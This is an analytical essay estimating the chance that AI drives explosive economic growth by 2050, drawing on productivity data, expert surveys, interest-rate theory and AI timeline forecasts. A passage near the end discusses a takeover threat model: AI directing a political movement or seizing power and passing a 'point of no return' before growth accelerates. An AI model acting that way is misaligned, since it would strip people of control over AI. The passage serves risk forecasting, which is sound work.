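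Fitting a straight line to capital's share of income is a smaller problem than it seems, even though the process is supposed to accelerate. In his own model, if capital starts with 40% of income and the capital stock grows 3% a year, capital's share rises by only about 0.6 percentage points a year at first. The actual trend was 0.47 points a year. A slow rise is therefore roughly what the model predicts many decades before an explosion, and we can't learn much more than that from the test.

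The fixed elasticity is a more serious weakness. If AI enables machines to do new kinds of work, substitution immediately becomes easier, and estimates based on data up to 2014 could not have reflected that change.

### The Stanford update

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the exercise with twelve indicators, updated monthly. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital. It drops the test of capital per unit of output because automation could raise that ratio at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, and lower it later, when each unit of capital should produce more. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026.

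| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour and in total factor productivity (TFP); growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

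TFP is the output that the quantities of labour and capital don't account for. To rate an indicator, the lab simulates a range of later values from the indicator's behaviour up to 2019, then checks where its latest one-year average falls in that range. An average in the top 5% counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. Six of the twelve indicators got one of these ratings, compared with the two or three that would by chance alone.

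This is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated range assumes that any earlier trend stopped in 2010. An indicator that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuations of historical trends, and it sees no decisive evidence of transformation overall.

The supply-chain measures are the most relevant to the theory that machines will build machines. They trace each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers and add up the share that goes to capital instead of labour. A share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without people. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, which is fairly good evidence that the feedback loop through physical production has not started. This evidence does not cover AI systems that improve software.

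### Growth and productivity in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in the three months. The bureau's first estimate of the annual rate was 3.4%. One fast quarter is not a sign of a boom, because quarterly growth is very erratic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

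In December 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, forecast that the American economy would grow 2.5% in 2026, 2.4% in 2027 and 2.2% in 2028 (*OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*, The Business Times, 2026). If the population grows by about 0.5% a year, growth per person will be about 2% in 2026 and 1.7% in 2028, no faster than the average since 1870. The OECD forecasts total world growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028.

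Productivity figures are better evidence of acceleration. In American businesses outside farming, output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the growth rate kept rising at the same proportional pace, it would reach 30% in about 2087. That extrapolation is generous, because the earlier period includes the financial crisis and the slow recovery that followed. The long-run average is about 2%, so most of the improvement is a return to normal.

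Economists disagree about whether AI had already raised productivity in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates productivity growth that year at about 2.7%. He thinks the United States is moving from a phase of investment in AI into a "harvest phase", when that investment begins to pay off, but he said that several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm a new trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, puts 2025 growth at about 1.9%. The next official reading, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, covers the year to the third quarter of 2026 and is little evidence for Brynjolfsson's view.

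Labour's share of business output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47% is counted as capital's share. At the pace Nordhaus measured, capital's share would reach 80% in the late 2090s, so twelve more years of data have barely changed his forecast. Automation could explain the decline in labour's share, but so could firms gaining more power to raise prices, which would let them keep more of their revenue as profit.

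### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because a data centre counts as output as soon as firms build it. The economist Jason Furman, cited in The Nightly, estimates that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) quotes the OECD's chief economist as saying that American digital investment as a share of GDP is now well above its dot-com peak.

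Spending of this kind lifts growth only while it rises faster than the rest of the economy. If AI investment goes from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, the extra growth ends. To add a point every year until 2050, AI investment would have to reach about a quarter of GDP. Some of the spending also goes abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, purchases by American consumers and private investors grew at a rate of 5.8%. GDP grew much more slowly, partly because imports rose.

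Even a rise in output per hour doesn't prove that AI has made work more efficient, because workers with more equipment of any kind usually produce more. TFP removes the contribution of equipment, so it better measures what firms gain from using AI. The Stanford lab finds no break in TFP.

Use of AI at work is still limited. In an OECD survey reported in Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), less than 10% of individuals used AI every day for work, and most firms that had adopted it had not reorganised their processes around it. If firms do not reorganise, code that programmers write faster with AI may wait longer for testing and approval.

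Low use also means that much of the gain from existing systems may still be ahead. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 of a percentage point to yearly productivity growth if it is used more widely and intensively. At the top of that range, income in 2050 would be about 15% higher than without AI. But adopting a fixed technology can't produce explosive growth by itself. If AI makes every worker 20% more productive and takes ten years to spread, it adds about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth during those years and nothing afterwards.

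Developers' revenue shows more directly what customers will pay for, and it has been growing very fast. Lianhe Zaobao's *OECD警告通胀与AI投资风险可破坏全球经济复苏* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's revenue had missed internal targets, which helped set off a fall in technology shares in December. A company can miss an ambitious target and still grow quickly, so this is evidence about investors' hopes more than about growth in 2050. AI revenue can also rise without raising GDP by the same amount. If a firm pays $1 million for an AI service instead of paying an outside agency $1 million for the same work, AI revenue rises while the firm's output stays the same.

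Fast growth in a small industry can also be almost invisible in total output. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles its output every year, while everything else grows 2% a year. How much the industry adds to total growth in later years depends on its prices.

| Year | Growth of the whole economy if the industry's relative price holds steady | Growth if its relative price halves each year |
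|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 31.4% | 2.1% |

In the middle column, the industry's share of spending grows, and total growth goes from ordinary to explosive in about five years. In the last column, its share of spending stays constant, so it adds a tenth of a percentage point to total growth each year however much it produces. Computing has behaved much more like the last column. Total growth alone would not distinguish the two cases in the first year or two, but the industry's share of spending would already differ. For AI, the useful evidence is therefore whether customers spend a growing share of their budgets on it as it gets cheaper.

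### What experts forecast

Experts who answer surveys can take account of things that have not yet affected the data, though their answers depend heavily on the question. In their 2018 survey, Christensen and colleagues asked experts about long-run growth without prompting them about AI. The mean forecast for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.06% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points.

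Those numbers describe average growth over about 90 years, so they rule out explosive growth less firmly than they seem to. If income grew 30% a year for one decade and 2% a year in the other eight, the average would be only about 4.8%. That is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, which has a chance of a little under 1% if the forecasts follow a bell curve. The experts probably weren't considering such a decade, so even this small probability reflects the shape of the curve more than their opinions.

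The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI directly in a newer survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It collected forecasts for the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the sample as 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 401 members of the public. The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can run research laboratories with some human help, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

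| AI in 2030 | Probability according to economists | Economists' median forecast of GDP growth in 2050, given the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | 47% | 2.8% |
| Rapid progress | 14% | 3.5% |

The growth figures come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and they refer to total GDP, so growth per person would be somewhat lower. AI experts were more optimistic than economists about the rapid scenario, with a median forecast of 5.3% for 2050. That is less than two percentage points above the economists' forecast, but almost 25 points below 30%. Morningstar compares the economists' figures with the American boom after the Second World War, when growth averaged about 4%.

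Economists justified their modest forecasts mainly on the grounds that new technology takes time to spread. That is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030, but a much less convincing one for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that already surpassed people at many tasks. Bottlenecks seem a better reason for modest forecasts, because the rapid scenario still leaves some work to people. The survey did not ask about full automation.

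Medians also hide small chances of extreme outcomes. An economist who gives a 90% chance to 3% growth and a 10% chance to 30% growth has a median forecast of 3%, the same as a colleague who considers explosive growth impossible. The survey therefore provides good evidence that most of these experts don't expect explosive growth even with rapid AI progress, but little evidence about whether they would put the chance at 10% or 0.1%.

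### What interest rates reveal

Investors have money at stake, which might make their forecasts more careful. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that long-term interest rates contain a forecast of this kind. The EMH of the title is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices already reflect what investors know. The argument starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

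r = ρ + θ·g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates have to rise to attract savings. With ρ at 1% and θ at one, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%.

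Fear of an AI catastrophe should also raise real interest rates, because people who might not live to spend their savings would rather spend now. The formula therefore doesn't require investors to agree on whether advanced AI will be good or bad, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

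The argument is strongest against near-certainty and weakens quickly at lower probabilities, as a calculation with the same values of ρ and θ shows. The calculation assumes that consumption grows 2% a year until 2040 and that investors in 2026 give some probability to growth of 30% a year from then on.

| Probability of 30% growth from 2040 | Ten-year real rate in 2026 | Thirty-year real rate in 2026 |
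|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 17.9% |

A bond pays a fixed sum, which would be worth almost nothing to people made about 160 times as rich by a boom, but would keep its full value if no boom came. A 10% chance of a boom can therefore lower the bond's price by at most about 10%, which over thirty years adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly return. A rise in government borrowing could easily have the same effect. So low long-term rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but they are compatible with a probability of 10%.

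There are also reasons to doubt the formula itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. An extra dollar matters less in the future if growth brings more of the goods people already have, but people might save more if they expect new goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Workers who expect machines to push down their wages also have a reason to save, even if average income is about to rise sharply. And people who fear extinction may still plan for survival, since their savings matter only if they survive.

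Real rates have recently risen slightly, which is the direction the theory predicts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which uses the yield on inflation-protected government bonds, rated the ten-year rate as neutral in the previous version of its tracker. By July 2026 it counted the rate as mild evidence, meaning it was between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the simulated range. But central banks have been raising rates to fight inflation, and governments are running large deficits, which can explain the rise without AI. The ten-year rate also covers growth only until 2036, so the thirty-year rate is more informative about an explosion in the 2040s.

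### What could become visible by 2030

Four more years of GDP data may do little to settle whether growth will become explosive. If frontier growth per person rises by a constant proportion each year, from 2% in 2026 to 30% in 2050, it will be only 3.1% in 2030 and will have averaged about 2.7% over the four years. If ordinary variation in growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points a year, a four-year average has a standard error of one point, so 2.7% would be hard to distinguish from 2%. A hyperbolic curve that reaches 30% in the same year would be even harder to detect.

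| Evidence | What would point to an explosion by 2030 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person | A four-year average above about 4% | Any path on which growth rises mainly after 2035 |
| TFP | A lasting rise well above its past range | Gains that remain inside AI companies |
| Capital's share along supply chains | A steep rise in electronics and machinery | Rapid progress in software alone |
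| Spending on AI services | A rising share of all spending even as prices fall | Free services and unpaid uses |
| Expert surveys | Much higher growth forecasts for the case of full automation | Small probabilities, if surveys report only medians |
| Thirty-year real interest rates | A rise of several points without high deficits or tight monetary policy | Probabilities of 10% or so, and anything that surprises investors |

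Evidence from production would be hard to dismiss. If factories began to make chips, robots and power equipment with very little labour at any stage, the supply-chain measures would rise even while those factories were too small to affect GDP. If the measures stayed flat, that would be evidence against an explosion in the early 2030s, because factories and the power stations that supply them take time to build, but it would be much weaker evidence against one in the late 2040s.

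## Turning the evidence into a probability for 2050

Explosive growth isn't visible in the data for 2026, so a forecast of it depends on several things that have yet to happen. Someone must build AI that can replace most human labour. Such AI must tend to push growth towards 30% a year, no lasting limit may stop it, and all of this must happen before 2050. A forecaster can estimate the steps separately and combine them:

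P = a × b × c + (1 − a) × q

Here d is the delay between the arrival of sufficient AI and 30% growth. The chance that such AI exists by the year 2050 − d is a, the chance that it would drive growth to 30% if nothing unexpected got in the way is b, and the chance that nothing does is c. Both b and c assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the steps don't have to be independent. The last term covers explosive growth without such AI, which the forecaster gives a chance of q.

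### Davidson's estimate for 2100

Davidson reasoned this way in 2021, asking when a "virtual worker" would exist, meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He thought such AI would soon develop the robots needed for physical work.

| Step | Davidson's probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual worker by 2080 (a) | 45% | Weighted average of three forecasts |
| It tends to drive explosive growth (b) | 80% | Growth theory, with an allowance for its failure |
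| No unexpected bottleneck prevents it (c) | 75% | Judgement, after very little research |
| Explosive growth without such AI (q) | 2% | Unknown causes, brain emulation or biotechnology |

The calculation is 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02, or about 28%, which he rounded to 30%.

Davidson combined three estimates to get the first input. He gave a weight of 0.7 to Cotra's method, and smaller equal weights to a survey of AI researchers and to his own study of comparable technologies. Cotra's best guess was 70% by 2080, but Davidson took 50% from her method because he doubted some of its faster paths. The estimate from the survey was 45%, and the one from his own study was 15%. For b, he began with the 80% weight he placed on theories in which growth comes from new ideas. He raised it to 90% because several other theories also predict explosive growth, then cut it back to 80% because all of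 them might fail in an economy where machines can replace everyone.

He wrote that on a different day he might have put the total as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Multiplying b by c gives a 60% chance of explosive growth once the AI exists, but he said he would have guessed about 75% if asked directly. Using 75% instead raises the total to 35%.

Davidson put the probability at about 40% that world output per person would grow by less than 1.5% a year for the rest of the century, which he equated roughly with frontier growth below 1%. By his estimates, slow growth was more likely than explosive growth. Most of the 40% comes from the case in which no virtual worker arrives and research slows along with population growth. That slowdown takes many decades, so the 40% doesn't apply to 2050. In the semi-endogenous calculations, growth per person is still at least 1.5% a year in 2050 even if the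 number of researchers shrinks slightly.

### Matching AI forecasts to the growth argument

Redoing the estimate for 2050 requires newer forecasts of AI, and these often date different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a slow forecast from the institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about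 20%, 40% and 60%.

This AGI is close to Davidson's virtual worker, but it may not be enough for the growth argument to hold. A firm that can hire someone for $50 an hour has little reason to pay $250 an hour for a machine that does the same work. Under the definition, people could also still be doing a tenth of the tasks, which could limit growth if those tasks are essential.

The forecasting group Sentinel, whose forecast is in the middle, expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, between 2028 and 2050, with a median of 2039. The growth argument requires only a virtual worker, which should come sooner. But Sentinel assumes that neither governments nor developers slow AI down and that no catastrophe intervenes, so its date is too early as an overall forecast. These two errors are in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

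The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts fast progress in AI. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gives this a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. AI that programs well can't necessarily run a hospital or a shipping company, so the growth argument needs later dates than these.

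The group's other milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, fits much better because it requires AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader interprets the group's chart as showing a 50% chance of this by about July 2029. The date appears to be the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had shorter timelines than the update's other forecaster. The group has since clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Its definition of the milestone sets no limit on cost.

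The Metaculus forecasting community gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to a table in *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions about AI. That date is later than Kokotajlo's for top-expert AI and earlier than Sentinel's for superintelligence.

### How long growth takes to follow

In the models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% after robots became able to replace every worker, because an economy needs time to build enough robots to add much to the human workforce. Davidson therefore required a virtual worker to exist 20 years before the end of his forecast. He considered this 20-year gap conservative, since he personally expected explosive growth within years of such AI.

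In the models from earlier sections, the delay between automation and explosive growth depends heavily on what the machines cost and how quickly they improve. If artificial workers cost $5,000 each, investment in them could sustain explosive growth almost as soon as firms deployed them widely. With ordinary capital and slow technological progress, full automation took roughly 40 to 55 years to produce 30% growth.

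Reorganisation could lengthen the delay before a new technology raises output. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) cites a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies with very wide uses, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Such technologies may reduce output at first, because firms had to restructure at considerable cost before they could benefit. A factory that replaces its staff with robots, for example, might lose months of production while it rebuilds its assembly lines.

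Earlier, weaker AI could shorten the delay by leading firms to start adapting sooner. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's later study, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that automating all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating the first 20%, where effective compute means computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If crossing that gap takes years, firms can build data centres and reorganise their work before AI can do every task, but if it takes months, most of the adjustment will still lie ahead when full automation becomes possible.

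The delay is also shorter for income per person at the frontier than for the world average that Davidson forecast. Each obstacle should be counted only once. A law that delays robots by five years adds five years to d, whereas a permanent shortage of something essential lowers c.

### Illustrative estimates

The next table combines the three AI forecasts with delays of 20, 10 and 2 years, using Davidson's 60% for b × c. It gives the chance that frontier income per person starts a sustained period of 30% growth by 2050.

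| AI forecast | Sufficient AI by 2030 / 2040 / 2048 | Explosive growth, 20-year delay | 10-year delay | 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | 5% / 22% / 36% | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Middle (Sentinel) | 17% / 54% / 83% | 10% | 32% | 50% |
| Fast (AI Futures Project) | 55% / 85% / 90% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

The AI probabilities involve some guesswork. The slow row is based on straight lines between the experts' dates and an assumed 5% by 2030. The middle row is based on an assumed 10% chance on either side of Sentinel's range. The fast row starts from the 50% chance by July 2029, and its later values are assumptions that allow for a substantial chance of being wrong. The table omits explosive growth by other routes, which would add less than a percentage point if Davidson's 2% were spread evenly over the century.

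These probabilities illustrate the method, and they range from 3% to 54%, so quoting any one of them alone would be misleading. The middle forecast with a ten-year delay gives 32% and serves as the baseline for changing the inputs one at a time.

| Input changed | Range tried | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20 years to 2 years | 10% to 50% |
| AI forecast | Slow to fast | 13% to 51% |
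| No limit prevents it (c) | 25% to 90% | 11% to 39% |
| AI tends to drive explosive growth (b) | 50% to 95% | 20% to 38% |
| Chance by other routes (q) | 0% to 2% | 32% to 33% |

The delay and the AI forecast affect the estimate most. AI arriving five years later has the same effect as a delay five years longer. If AI progress is slow, shortening the delay from 20 years to 2 multiplies the probability by about seven. If progress is fast, AI probably arrives early enough anyway, and the estimate depends mostly on b and c. Even certainty about AI could not raise the estimate above 60% unless b or c changed.

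Davidson's 60% seems too high for 2050. Erdil and Besiroglu's rough cost of an artificial worker is at the threshold for explosive growth, so a modest error in that cost could mean that growth no longer tends towards 30%. A few tasks that still need people could also hold growth well below 30%, and Davidson had done little research on bottlenecks when he set c at 75%. A probability of 50% each for b and c seems more reasonable, which gives 25% for both together.

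If we use that lower figure and weight the three delays equally, the slow, middle and fast forecasts give probabilities of about 5%, 13% and 19%. Allowing for a deliberate slowdown lowers the middle and fast figures. For example, a 30% chance of a slowdown that postpones AI by ten years cuts the middle figure from 13% to 11%. About 10% is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it rests on judgements on which informed people could easily differ by a factor of two or three.

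The estimate should also fall as years pass without a boom. Someone who accepts the fast forecast, a two-year delay and Davidson's 60% would put the chance of explosive growth at 30% by mid-2031 and 54% by 2050. If growth is still ordinary in mid-2031, the chance of explosive growth by 2050 falls to (54 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 34%. An estimate based on the slow forecast would hardly change, because such an early boom was already unlikely under that forecast.

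### What growth can say about AI, and what it can't

Past growth affects this calculation mainly through b. If the feedback between output, people and ideas explains the old acceleration, artificial workers are more likely to restart it. The record also implies a small chance of a new acceleration from some unknown cause. But it barely helps us estimate a, because we can't infer from wages in eighteenth-century England when engineers will build a virtual worker.

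The past century's steady growth is not strong evidence against a later boom caused by AI, because people who expect such a boom also predict steady growth until AI can replace workers.

In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo read a date of 2037 for transformative AI off Roodman's curve but advised against using it, because studies of computing and algorithms contain far more relevant information. He thought the curve was still useful for answering people who dismiss transformative AI as contrary to historical trends. He suggested that anyone who did want a date from it should move the median considerably later and widen the range.

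Kokotajlo argues more broadly that faster growth would be an effect of AI and would lag behind it. He compares predicting when AI will arrive by extrapolating GDP to predicting fossil fuel use by extrapolating global temperatures. Because AI could become much more capable while growth stayed normal, he rejects the claim that anyone who gives even odds to transformative AI by 2032 must have expected 8% world growth by 2025.

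He also argues that AI could do irreversible harm before GDP accelerates. For safety, he thinks the important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. A very capable system costing a million dollars a day might be worth using to direct a political movement, but far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Taking power might also be quicker than designing new products, building factories and distributing the output worldwide. Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves, so that little of it reached the market.

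The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best reply, which Kokotajlo reports in a later review of his essay. AI products have much shorter development cycles than older technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely within months or a few years, before a substantially better one existed. Growth would then rise before AI became powerful enough to take control. This argument is persuasive for software that customers can use immediately, but weaker for AI whose economic value depends on new factories, and it doesn't cover systems that developers keep secret.

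Kokotajlo's historical example has not held up as well. He noted that European empires already dominated the oceans and much of the Americas by 1700, before world output clearly accelerated. A commenter on his essay replied that the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was fast by ancient standards. At that rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, whereas the usual estimates for the world imply growth nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that the example supports his case less than he had thought.

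His main point doesn't depend on that example. AI can have large effects that barely change GDP, and many forecasters expect some. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. A loss of $100 billion would be well under 1% of a year's American output. So a low probability of explosive growth is no reason to expect AI to be unimportant or safe.

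### Common errors in combining the evidence

Many mistakes in these forecasts push the answer in a predictable direction.

| Error | Effect on the chance of explosive growth by 2050 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the old acceleration twice | Too high | Using it to raise b, then averaging the result with Roodman's curve |
| Counting the flat twentieth century twice | Too low | Using it to lower b, then cutting the final answer for the same reason |
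| Mixing total and per-person growth | Usually too high | Applying a date fitted to world output to frontier incomes |
| Treating a model's interval as the full uncertainty | Too low for constant-growth models, too high for Roodman's | Ignoring the chance that the equation is wrong |
| Reading "not ruled out" as "likely" | Too high | Treating a chance above 10% as a prediction |
| Using a date for weaker AI | Too high | Starting the calculation from an Automated Coder |
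| Treating a conditional date as an overall one | Too high | Reading the experts' median of 2050 as a 50% chance of AGI by then |
| Counting one obstacle in both d and c | Too low | Adding ten years for regulation, then lowering c for it as well |

Averaging the middle forecast with Roodman's model would count some history twice, because Davidson's b already relies partly on theories that explain the acceleration Roodman's model extrapolates. Roodman's model gives a 70% chance of explosive growth in world output by 2050, and averaging that with the 32% from the middle forecast with a ten-year delay gives 51%. The average also mixes total output with frontier income per person, and it gives half the weight to a curve that has overestimated growth for decades.

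A model's probabilities apply only if its equation is right. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that Roodman's model describes the coming decades would get seven percentage points from its 70% forecast, and would need a separate forecast for the other 90%. Likewise, the near-zero probability from models that assume constant growth leaves out the chance that AI changes the growth process, which is what the forecast is supposed to assess.

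In the main text, Davidson assigns explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10%, by multiplying a chance above 30% that sufficient AI arrives in time by a chance above one third that explosive growth follows. He chose these lower limits to show that economics doesn't justify dismissing the possibility. His fuller estimate is 30%, so he still thought explosive growth more likely not to happen, even with 50 more years than a forecast for 2050 allows.
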